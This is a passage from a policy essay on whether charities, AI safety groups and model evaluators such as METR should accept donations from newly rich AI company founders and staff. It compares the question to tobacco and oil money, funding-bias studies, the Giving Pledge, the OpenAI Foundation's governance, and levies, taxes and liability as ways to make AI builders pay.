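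Gladden had written an essay called "Tainted Money" ten years earlier. He believed that Rockefeller's company, Standard Oil, had crushed its competitors unfairly, partly through secret rebates from the railways. He thought churches that took the gift would be honouring Rockefeller and entering a kind of partnership with him, and would find it harder to condemn the methods that had made him rich.

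The board's officers answered, in effect, that they were responsible for how they spent money and the giver was responsible for how he got it. They said they had no authority to judge donors and no means of investigating everyone who gave to the missions. This defence sounded weaker once it came out that the board had asked Rockefeller for the money. At the board's annual meeting that September, Gladden proposed that its officers should not solicit gifts from people who had made their money in morally reprehensible or socially injurious ways. The board set the proposal aside and kept the gift.

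Gladden's rule against soliciting is easier to defend than a rule against accepting, because a charity that approaches a rich man has chosen him as a donor. A rule against soliciting would affect many charities today. In KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, expects anyone who can find a new AI billionaire's phone number to be "knocking down their door". But Gladden's rule applies only to people whose gains are injurious, and defenders of the AI builders deny that the builders' gains are.

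The missionaries had little independence to lose, since they worked abroad and had no part in regulating oil. Gladden worried more about the churches at home, which did speak about monopolies. His worry applies more strongly to AI, because Rockefeller had already beaten most of his rivals by 1905, whereas a watchdog that keeps quiet about an AI model could allow a disaster that someone might still have prevented.

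George Bernard Shaw took the other side in *Major Barbara*, a play that opened in London in November 1905. Barbara, a Salvation Army officer, resigns when the Army takes money from a whisky distiller and from her father, who makes weapons. Shaw defended the Army in his preface. He thought that nearly all money in an unjust society has been involved in wrongdoing, so nobody can separate the clean money from the tainted. This is a good answer to somebody who wants to accept only clean money, but it doesn't help a charity judge whether a particular donor will expect something in return.

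### The tobacco company's foundation

In September 2017, Philip Morris International, which sells Marlboro cigarettes outside the United States, promised a new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World about $80 million a year for 12 years, or nearly $1 billion in total. The foundation's first president, Derek Yach, had helped create the international tobacco treaty while working at the World Health Organization (WHO). He said the foundation would be independent of the company and would fund research into helping smokers quit or switch to less harmful products.

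The WHO refused to work with the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, which Philip Morris International funded. Within about two weeks of the foundation's launch, it urged governments and everyone in public health to refuse too. It argued that a cigarette company's interests conflict with public health, and that Philip Morris was still fighting taxes and packaging laws known to reduce smoking. The company also sold heated tobacco devices, so research in favour of switching products could help its sales. In January 2018, the deans of 17 North American schools of public health said their schools would not take the foundation's money.

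Legg and colleagues (2019, *The Lancet*) found from the 2018 tax return of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World that Philip Morris was its only funder and that the foundation had spent more on communications than on research grants. Philip Morris later cut its yearly payments by more than half. In 2023 it made a final payment of $122.5 million, and the foundation promised to take no more money from the tobacco industry. The foundation now calls itself Global Action to End Smoking.

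Since that last payment, Philip Morris has had no future grant to withhold, so the foundation can probably criticise the company more freely. Many tobacco-control campaigners still avoid the foundation because its money came from cigarettes. A single large gift with no conditions may therefore protect a recipient's independence without restoring the public's trust. But the foundation's record is a poor test of whether tobacco money can pay for good research, because the boycott kept away many researchers who might have done it.

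A donor's money may change what charities and watchdogs say even if the donor is sincere. This concern applies to AI builders too, although they can object to being compared with tobacco companies. Cigarettes kill up to half of the people who keep smoking them, and tobacco companies spent decades denying the danger, while Anthropic warns people about its product and has supported regulating it.

### How funding affects what recipients say

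The most dramatic evidence comes from research on passive smoking. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews. Authors with ties to the tobacco industry wrote 31 of them, and 29 of those (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful. Only 10 of the other 75 (13%) did. After Barnes and Bero adjusted for other differences between the reviews, such as quality and peer review, the odds of finding no harm were still about 88 times higher for authors with industry ties. The range of uncertainty is wide, from 16 to 476, because only two reviews by these authors reached the other conclusion.

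Tobacco companies looked for scientists who already doubted the evidence and paid them to write and speak. Much of the difference may therefore come from whom the companies chose, so these figures don't show that the companies changed anybody's mind.

Medical trials are a better guide to how ordinary funding works. The Cochrane review *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked, so if 50 of 100 other studies reported this, about 64 of 100 sponsored studies would. The sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion overall.

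By the usual checks on method, the sponsored studies were at least as sound as the others. The difference in results could come from earlier choices, such as testing a new drug against too small a dose of an old one. Companies may also pay mostly for trials they expect to succeed, which would raise their success rate without any dishonesty. The written conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often than in other studies, which is harder to explain innocently.

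*Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini, Fisman and colleagues, 2021) compared the comments that companies and nonprofits submitted on proposed American federal rules, which are open to comment from anyone, between 2003 and 2016. After a company's foundation gave to a nonprofit, the nonprofit was roughly three-quarters more likely to comment on the same rules as the company, though the initial likelihood was very low. Its comments also resembled the company's more than other nonprofits' comments did. When the company's grantees had commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to what the company had written.

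The timing of the gifts helps distinguish influence from agreement. If a company gave only because it liked a nonprofit's views, the two should have commented on the same rules about as often before the gift as after it. But a company might also give to an old ally when it hears that the ally is about to comment, or the gift might pay for comments that the nonprofit had always wanted to write.

Donors can change a debate even if they only fund people who already agree with them. Suppose ten groups with equal budgets work on AI policy, and five want a pause while five want careful development. If AI company staff double the budgets of the second five, those groups will do two-thirds of the spending, even though nobody has changed their mind. Legislators will hear more from them, and young researchers will find more jobs with them.

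Anthropic has itself become a large donor to advocacy. In July, Anthropic (2026) announced a second $20 million for Public First Action and said that neither gift may go towards electing candidates. Officials who hear from Public First Action can find out who funds it and take that into account. The gifts described in *Hall of Mirrors* were much harder to trace, so regulators may have thought they were hearing from independent groups.

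### A bed-net charity and a model evaluator

The four reasons for refusal apply very unevenly to the likely recipients of AI money. A charity that hands out bed nets doesn't judge AI models, and donors can check its work by counting nets and measuring malaria. If it accepts $10 million from an Anthropic founder, it will probably do as good a job as with anyone else's money. The founder's reputation may benefit, perhaps more than it would from paying for a technical report, but saving 2,000 lives seems to matter much more than that.

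A charity could still come to depend on AI. Several charities are already preparing to grow. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has stocked up on the $15 mobile phones that recipients need to receive it, according to KSL. In July, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expects much more money for such work. If half of a charity's income came from Anthropic shares, its directors might be tempted to speak against a law that would lower the share price. Shorb says effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. They had good reason to, since Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation left charities without promised grants when FTX collapsed.

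An evaluator is in a much worse position to take the money. METR is a nonprofit that tests whether advanced AI systems could slip out of their developers' control, and it has assessed models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Its conclusions are often matters of judgement that an outsider can't check. If it took money from Anthropic's founders and then found one of the company's models safe, people would wonder whether the money had influenced the finding, and METR might have no good way to reassure them. According to *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), METR's own conflict-of-interest policy asks staff to imagine publishing every detail of a conflict and to consider whether a reasonable outsider would then trust the assessment materially less.

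### What the recipients' rules say

METR has tightened its rules on donations as AI staff have grown richer. In an earlier fundraising post, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, it was open to gifts from AI company employees who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. In March 2026, it told Transformer that it took no money from AI companies, their executives or the people it worked with directly on major decisions about risk, and that in practice it was usually stricter. By 25 November, six days after Anthropic's shares began trading, METR's *Why donate?* ruled out any donation made by, or at the direction of, an employee of a leading AI company. This should also cover grants that an employee recommends from a donor-advised fund.

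The rule doesn't cover investors such as Jaan Tallinn, and METR lists his Survival and Flourishing Fund among its supporters. It is also unclear whether the rule applies when an employee gives to a pooled fund whose managers then choose to support METR. But METR has many other backers, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the British government's AI Security Institute, so no single backer can easily threaten its survival.

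Other organisations have made different choices. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, refuses donations from the companies that build the most advanced AI and from their employees. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which all work on AI risk, had no published policy on gifts from those employees when Transformer asked in March. None of these organisations seems to have announced a new rule since the listing.

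Some evaluators are trying to agree on common standards. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations, published a standard called AEF-1 in December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* says Transluce founded and chairs the forum. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) says the standard covers access to models, recusal, and pay that depends on results. In September, after Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, the forum published an open letter. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) says that a company should not own or govern its evaluators, have other significant business with them, or pay them more for a favourable finding. It says evaluators should also disclose and reduce other conflicts of interest. An evaluator could meet the first three conditions and still get most of its money from the company's staff.

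Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher and one of the forum's sharpest critics, thinks AEF-1 has serious gaps. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he reads the standard as missing recent employment and pending job offers, and as allowing donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He imagines a man who gives his sister his shares in the AI company they founded together and sets up an evaluator with money from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company's model, she offers him a job at four times his salary. Few real evaluators will have families like this, but some of the gaps are easy to close. For instance, a rule could require donors to declare their AI shares and bar evaluators from negotiating for a job with a company they are assessing.

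### Overseers who live on the staff's money

The biggest worry is who will pay for AI oversight in a few years. According to Transformer, Anthropic's safety policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky has pointed out that the company's employees know many people in AI safety and "could be a major source of donations" to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. A reviewer that accepts cash donations from employees owns no part of Anthropic, so it might satisfy the policy while depending on Anthropic's shareholders for its budget.

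The sums could be enormous for a field as small as AI safety. The roughly $23 billion that employees have pledged is nearly three times what Coefficient Giving has directed to all its causes since 2014. If they gave a tenth of it to AI safety, the field would receive $2.3 billion, and groups that turned the money down would have to compete for staff with groups that took it. A commenter quoted in Transformer warned that critics could portray organisations that accept the money as "a lobbying arm of Anthropic equity holders".

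Bak-Coleman thinks much of the field already has this problem. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and people move between all three. He asks how readers would feel if the companies were BP and Shell, a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" paid for the oversight, and the overseers were called "Cleaner Futures". He isn't persuaded by the answer that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, because he objects to the structure rather than to anyone's intentions. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, argues more gently that safety-minded funders kept evaluators running when hardly anyone else would pay for their work, but that those ties now look like conflicts of interest and could become a political burden.

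The comparison with oil captures the public's suspicions, but it leaves out what could happen if evaluators refuse the money. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations that developers cited in 75 system cards, the reports they publish about their models. Developers had carried out 68% of these evaluations themselves. Some of the outside evaluators took money from developers they helped to evaluate, and much of their other funding came from a few sources. If outside evaluators shrink for lack of money, developers will probably do even more of the evaluations themselves.

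Refusing money also makes it harder for a watchdog to hire when the donors' company is competing for the same staff. METR says in its fundraising post that it needs researchers who might otherwise work at AI companies, and that "skyrocketing" pay there makes them hard to recruit. A watchdog that can't afford good researchers may miss a danger that a less independent one would have found.

So a reasonable rule depends on what other funding the evaluator could get. METR can refuse gifts from AI company employees because foundations and governments support it. A new group with no other backers might do better to accept some, if it publishes the donors' names and AI holdings and limits how much any one company's staff may give. It should also prefer funding for several years at once, since a donor has less power over a group that doesn't need a renewal soon. METR's old ceiling of just under half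 of its income seems too high for such a limit, because few organisations could lose that much without cutting staff.

The philosopher Leif Wenar, a harsh critic of effective altruism, told Transformer that paying people to hold you accountable is always risky and won't work well without binding industry-wide rules. Yet he would be "very enthusiastic" about Anthropic employees spending their money on improving AI, because they know more about that than about poverty. Both views make sense if employees pay for research whose results others can check, while someone else pays the people who judge their company. Under one proposal, reported in Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, AI companies would pay into a common fund.

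### Groups that want a pause

Campaigners for a pause have the opposite problem, because they expect to get very little of the money. Holly Elmore charges that Coefficient Giving turned PauseAI US down for Anthropic's sake. Coefficient Giving's published position doesn't directly address that charge, but in an October 2025 post quoted by Transformer, the funder admitted that it held "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety and asked other donors to "correct our blind spots and make new bets".

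This answers the complaint that one funder has too much influence better than it answers Elmore's claim about that funder's motives. It also works only if the new donors see things differently, and Anthropic's staff may not. Transformer suggests that many of them share a worldview with the organisations that monitor the company. If they follow Coefficient's advice about where to give, the field will have more donors but will still overlook much the same things.

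A few Anthropic employees may support a pause in AI development even though it would probably lower the value of their shares. Their gifts would therefore be less suspicious than most. A group campaigning for a pause would have little reason to soften its criticism of Anthropic if it accepted them, though it might find it harder to condemn everyone who works there.

OpenAI's critics have already had to decide whether to take such gifts. PICO California, a network of community and faith groups, belongs to Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organisations that presses the OpenAI Foundation to be more independent of the company. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that PICO accepted $450,000 from the Foundation, with no limits on advocacy beyond the usual ones for charities, and said it would stay in the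 coalition. This shows that a recipient can take the money and keep up the pressure, at least for a while, though doing so will be harder if PICO wants a second grant.

Some critics called a separate $2 million OpenAI programme that funds research into the harms of AI "grantwashing". They feared that small grants would give researchers a conflict of interest while leaving the largest risks unstudied. The programme is too small to buy the silence of a whole field, but also too small to pay for much research.

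### Access as a kind of payment

An evaluator that accepts no donations from AI companies can still depend on them. METR takes no money from the companies but uses "significant free tokens" (free use of their models) for its research. It also needs their permission to see models before release, which no outside donor can provide.

In November, OpenAI announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its models and safeguards. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI controls much of what they may see. For example, it can choose which employees Apollo's staff speak to, and Transluce can use only models and documents that OpenAI has approved. METR's assessment will be narrower than the one it proposed in October. (The magazine's publisher has sued OpenAI, so this critic has a conflict of interest too.)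 Some limits are reasonable, since a company has to protect its most valuable secrets. But an evaluator may worry that the company won't invite it back after a harsh report, and that could influence it as much as a donation would.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) concludes that independent evaluation currently relies on the goodwill of a few companies. It warns of industry capture, in which overseers come to serve the businesses they oversee, and of ideological capture by people who share one outlook. METR's ban on gifts from AI company employees reduces the risk of industry capture but not of ideological capture, because its staff can share Anthropic's view of AI without taking its money.

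## Whether repair should be left to the builder's choice

Even if the founders keep their promises, the watchdogs stay honest and the money does a great deal of good, the builder has still decided how much it owes, who should get it and when. A driver who runs somebody over doesn't have that freedom. A court or an insurer settles the amount, and the driver can't send the money to a charity instead of the victim because he thinks it would do more good there.

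Bella DeVaan studies the giving of the very rich at the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive research group. When Anthropic announced a $150 million programme called Claude Corps in June 2026, she objected that the public should define what an AI company owes. "The fox can’t guard the henhouse," she said. *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits* (Gamboa, 2026) reports that the programme will place 1,000 fellows trained to use Claude with nonprofits for a year. At least 400 hosts will also get $10,000 and free Claude credits.

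The head of one host organisation said she was thrilled, and many charities probably do want help with AI. But Claude Corps also gets them used to Anthropic's product, and a bookkeeper who had lost her job to AI might have chosen something else. Daniela Amodei says the company will evaluate the programme after a year and hopes other people will build on it. That is sensible, but it leaves the choice with Anthropic.

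### Philanthropy as power

Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, and Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, debated who should make such choices on 9 July 2026. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* gives an edited transcript. (Berger's organisation helps to fund the magazine.)

Reich argued that large gifts turn private wealth into public influence, and that a democracy should scrutinise this power rather than be grateful for it. He imagined Bill Gates watching a documentary about a foreign school curriculum while exercising, liking it, and launching a pilot in American schools. Reich said he has ideas about education too, but not the money to try them out on other people's children. He added that taxpayers subsidise such gifts through tax relief. He still sees a use for big philanthropy, because donors can fund long experiments that markets and elected governments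 won't attempt, then ask a legislature to adopt the ones that work.

Berger sees a billionaire's gift as much like an ordinary person's, since both donors are trying to improve the world as they understand it. He thinks Reich's demand for public justification leaves too little room for individual freedom. He also points out that governments neglect people who need a malaria vaccine, who can't vote in American elections and are too poor to interest drug companies. Reich admits that his framework doesn't transfer easily to global giving, because there is no world government to appeal to. He calls humanitarian aid a worthy Band-Aid, second best to a state that can look after its own people.

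Berger seems right about money that a giver is free to spend as she likes. But by Broome's reasoning about carbon, helping strangers can't settle what a builder owes the people it has endangered. Berger's argument therefore defends unrelated gifts much better than it defends letting a builder choose how to repair its own damage. Reich's argument has a different problem with AI, because the danger crosses borders. If Congress decided what Anthropic owed, a schoolteacher in Osaka would have no more say than she has now.

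### Control of the OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI might seem to have solved the problem, since a charity holds the money and controls the company. In *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*, Taylor (2025) promised that the nonprofit would keep its authority over the company. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, negotiated conditions before letting the reorganisation go ahead. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General, 2025), he said the conditions would ensure that charitable assets served their intended purpose and that safety came first.

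Critics doubt that the Foundation would ever use its control against the company. Catherine Bracy, who runs the nonprofit TechEquity, said in Vox's *OpenAI accidentally built one of the world’s richest charities. Now what?* (2026) that "they’re never going to make a decision that is bad for the company". Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the agreement's first year. One of the two who don't is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September, about six weeks before California's deadline for adding a second such director. For the Foundation to block a plan that the company's board had approved, several of the other nine would have to change their minds between meetings.

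Other charities that came out of businesses, or own them, are more separate from those businesses. When California's nonprofit health insurers became for-profit companies in the 1990s, they had to leave their charitable assets to separately governed foundations, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy recounts. Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation controls a drug company but has a fully independent board. One advantage of OpenAI's arrangement is that its directors know the company well enough to question its managers. The company's pauses in 2026 are weak evidence that the Foundation restrains it, because managers who feared another embarrassing incident might have paused even without a foundation above them.

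The Foundation could at least reduce its financial reason to side with the company. Bracy (2026) explains in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that a special "Class N" share lets the Foundation control the company's board even if it sells its 26% stake. It could therefore sell shares gradually without losing that control. The Eyes on OpenAI coalition already wants the Foundation to diversify its assets, mainly because a fall in AI valuations could wipe out much of the charity's wealth. Selling shares wouldn't address the problem of directors who sit on both boards, though.

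### How well billionaires keep their pledges

The Anthropic founders' promise resembles the Giving Pledge, which Gates, Melinda French Gates and the investor Warren Buffett started in 2010. Its signers promise to give away at least half of their wealth during their lives or in their wills, but nobody can force them to do it. In *The Giving Pledge at 15*, Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2025) tried to work out how many had kept their promise.

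They divided each signer's known gifts by the sum of those gifts and the signer's remaining wealth. John and Laura Arnold, for example, had given $4.76 billion and had $2.93 billion left, so they had given 62%. Among the 32 American signers from 2010 who were still alive and still billionaires, only the Arnolds had given more than half, and the average for the group was 17.8%. Of 22 American signers who had died, eight had given at least half, and the average was 43%.

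Fortune (2025) reported that only nine of the 256 signers had kept the promise. That figure adds the Arnolds to eight signers who had died, but Collins and colleagues never checked whether most of the 256 had kept it.

The method is harsh on the living, who have until their deaths to give. Looking only at people who are still billionaires also leaves out seven who fell below a billion dollars at least partly because they gave so much. The method also counts old gifts at their original value but remaining wealth at its current value. Buffett had given about $55 billion and had $162 billion left, so by this method he had given 25% of his fortune. But the shares he began giving away in 2006 would have been worth much more by 2025, so he has given up a larger part of his fortune than 25%. Collins and colleagues also admit that they can't see every private gift.

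In another way the method is lenient, because it counts money as given once it reaches a signer's own foundation. About 80% of the $206 billion that the 2010 signers had given went to private foundations, and much of it was still there.

The results for the 22 signers who have died are more reliable because they have no time left to keep the promise, although the group is small and lawyers are still settling some of the estates. Only about a third of them kept it. Living signers can also change their minds. Entrepreneur's *Warren Buffett Defends the Giving Pledge as ‘Billionaire Backlash’ Grows* reports that the cryptocurrency executive Brian Armstrong's letter disappeared from the pledge's website in 2024, and that Larry Ellison of Oracle said in 2025 that he was "amending" his commitment. *Peter Thiel is actively convincing billionaires to abandon the Giving Pledge* (Angelo, 2026) reports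 that Thiel, an investor, has been urging signers to withdraw.

This record is a reason to discount any promise that the giver can revoke. The AI founders' promise has one advantage because it covers 80% of their shares. Many Giving Pledge signers fell behind because their fortunes grew faster than they gave, but a rising share price doesn't change how many shares a founder has left to give. Outsiders could judge the founders by counting the shares they have given away.

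Even then, the money might be slow to reach anyone. Allardice and Goldberg (2026), in *AI is creating a new wave of philanthropists*, say that donor-advised funds hold more than $300 billion and pay out only about a quarter of it each year, with some of that going to other donor-advised funds. They run GiveDirectly and Founders Pledge, which would gain from faster giving. Berger is less worried, because he believes these funds pay out around 20% a year on average, well above the 5% the law requires of private foundations. Reich replied that some accounts can pay out nothing for decades even when the average is high.

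Reich also said that wealthy people have tended to give only 1% to 1.5% of their wealth a year, while some forecasts for the new AI donors assume about 10%. On the founders' $112 billion, the historical rate would produce at most $1.7 billion a year, compared with about $11 billion at the forecast rate. If the worst dangers arrive within ten years, how fast the founders give may matter more than whether they eventually keep their word.

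### Four ways to make builders pay

Governments could take some or all of these decisions away from the builder. The main options differ in who decides, who pays and when.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who pays | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary gift | The builder | The builder, with help from taxpayers through tax relief | When the builder chooses |
| Tax on AI profits or gains | The legislature | Companies or shareholders, careful or not | Once there are profits or sales of shares |
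| Levy tied to the harm | The legislature sets the rate and public bodies choose the projects | Every firm in the industry | Every year, whether or not there has been an accident |
| Liability with compulsory insurance | Courts and insurers | The firm that causes the harm | Premiums beforehand, damages afterwards |
| Public ownership of shares | The government or a public fund | Existing shareholders, who give up part of the company | When the shares pay dividends or the fund sells them |

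Dario Amodei supports taxes of this kind. In January 2026 he made what he called "a pragmatic argument" to billionaires for higher taxes on AI wealth, writing that if they didn't back a good version, they would get "a bad version designed by a mob" (quoted in Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks*). In June he suggested that taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could pay for a universal basic income, according to Huamani's *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (2026).

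But he proposed the basic income only for a future in which AI permanently reduces the demand for workers. Anthropic's plan likewise reserves basic income for an "unprecedented" level of unemployment, beyond its scenarios of 5% and 10%. A tax introduced only at that point would start after many people had already lost their jobs.

A higher capital gains tax would also take little from the shares the founders have pledged. As Berger noted, American donors can give away shares that have risen in value without paying this tax. At the top federal rate of 23.8%, the founders would owe roughly $27 billion if they sold their pledged shares, but nothing if they gave them to charity. The tax would fall mostly on investors and staff who keep their gains. A critic could call that convenient for Amodei, but it is also a good feature of the tax, because those gains would otherwise do nothing for the people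 AI harms.

Public ownership would give people part of the profits even if no one could prove that AI had harmed them. OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in April, and Sam Altman later discussed a public stake in AI companies with Senator Bernie Sanders. When Anthropic announced its own fund, Elon Musk recommended "giving the shares directly to the public", according to The Straits Times. But a government with a large stake would have the same conflict of interest as the founders whenever it considered a strict safety rule.

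Liability is a better way to distinguish careful companies from careless ones, because only companies that cause harm have to pay. If insurance were compulsory, insurers could also charge a reckless company more before anything went wrong, and victims would get some compensation even if the company went bankrupt.

Both stop working when the harm is larger than anyone can pay for. Suppose a pathogen designed with AI killed 10 million people and courts awarded $1 million for each death. The total would be $10 trillion, nearly seven times Anthropic's value when it went public, and the company's shares would presumably be worth very little after such a disaster. The economist Steven Shavell argued in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that someone who can't pay for all the harm he might do has too little reason to prevent it. If everyone died, there would be no one left to sue, no court and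 no insurer, so the threat of a lawsuit would add nothing to the builder's own fear of dying.

Nuclear power shows roughly how much insurance can cover. American operators must buy about $500 million of coverage for each site and share the cost of a bigger accident among themselves, up to about $16 billion. Congress would have to decide who pays for any damage beyond that.

The law professor Gabriel Weil suggested a partial remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a small accident shows that a company risked a disaster too large for it to pay for, courts could add punitive damages for that risk. A company whose agents broke into someone else's computers might then owe far more than the cost of repairs. Builders would have to pay before any disaster that left no one to collect damages. But this works only if small accidents come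 first, and judges would have to estimate a risk that experts can't agree on.

### Britain's gambling levy

Britain recently replaced voluntary payments from a harmful industry with compulsory ones. Gambling companies used to choose how much to give for research, prevention and treatment of gambling harm. Most of the money went through the charity GambleAware, which commissioned services around the country. Some companies gave as little as £1 a year. Critics also disliked the industry's influence, and LabourList's *The politics of the Gambling Levy money* (2026) calls the old system "too closely aligned with gambling sector narratives".

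In April 2025, the government introduced a statutory levy on what gambling companies keep from customers' stakes after paying out winnings. Online operators pay 1.1%, casinos and betting shops pay 0.5%, and activities such as charity lotteries pay 0.1%. Half of the money goes to treatment, 30% to prevention and 20% to research, according to NHS England's *Gambling Harms Treatment Programme*. The government said the industry would have no say in how public bodies spent it, as Racing Post's *Government confirms plans to introduce new £100 million levy on gambling operators* reported.

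The levy raised just under £120 million in its first year, according to Civil Society's *Short-term fund ‘rapidly’ set up after gambling levy raises £120m* (2026). GambleAware had been receiving around £50 million a year in voluntary donations. But the handover has not been smooth. GambleAware has closed, and charities told SBC News (2026) that they feared for the future of the services it had supported. The government had to set up a temporary fund quickly.

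LabourList also reports that some independent charities couldn't apply for the first round of prevention money, and that people fear the old system will continue under another name. *OHID reveals first recipients of £25m gambling harm prevention grants* (SBC News, 2026) lists GamCare, which had relied on the industry's donations for years. GamCare may have received its grant simply because it is good at the work. It is too early to say whether the levy has reduced gambling harm, because the National Health Service took over commissioning treatment in England only in April 2026.

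The levy's main advantage is that even ungenerous companies have to pay it. Its weakness as a model for AI is that it is small. At the 1.1% rate, a company with $50 billion of revenue would pay $550 million a year and would need about two centuries to match what Anthropic's founders have promised, though legislators could set a higher rate. A flat rate also gives a company no reason to make its product safer, since careless and careful companies pay the same percentage.

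### Whether giving weakens the demand for regulation

In 2005, Parliament gave British ministers the power to impose a levy on gambling companies. Ministers did not use it for almost twenty years, during which companies gave voluntarily. The donations may have made a levy seem unnecessary, but ministers could have had other reasons to wait, including the industry's lobbying and the taxes it already paid.

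The best experimental evidence comes from environmental policy. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz asked voters, activists and government officials how they would respond when companies adopted voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict government rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined. The companies were restraining themselves rather than giving money away, so charitable pledges might have a weaker effect, or they might have a stronger one because $112 billion is a large sum.

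American politics in 2026 shows little sign of such an effect. In California, unions said they had gathered more than 1.5 million signatures for a one-time 5% tax on billionaires, according to Axios, and Senator Elizabeth Warren called for new taxes on wealth and data centres. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to "block or deter" the release of models that could cause catastrophic harm, Huamani reports. But nobody knows how much stronger the demand for rules would be without the pledges.

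Builders can reply that a compulsory levy could cover what they owe for the risk and still leave them free to give as much as they like to anything else. Gifts can also reach people whom a national levy would probably miss, since the British money stays in Britain and an American levy would mostly help Americans.

A tax can even encourage giving. Albert Lee Ueltschi, who made his fortune in aviation training and signed the Giving Pledge in 2012, wrote a will that left nothing to charity if the United States had no estate tax when he died. Collins and colleagues found that his charities received their bequests only because Congress had restored the tax before his death.
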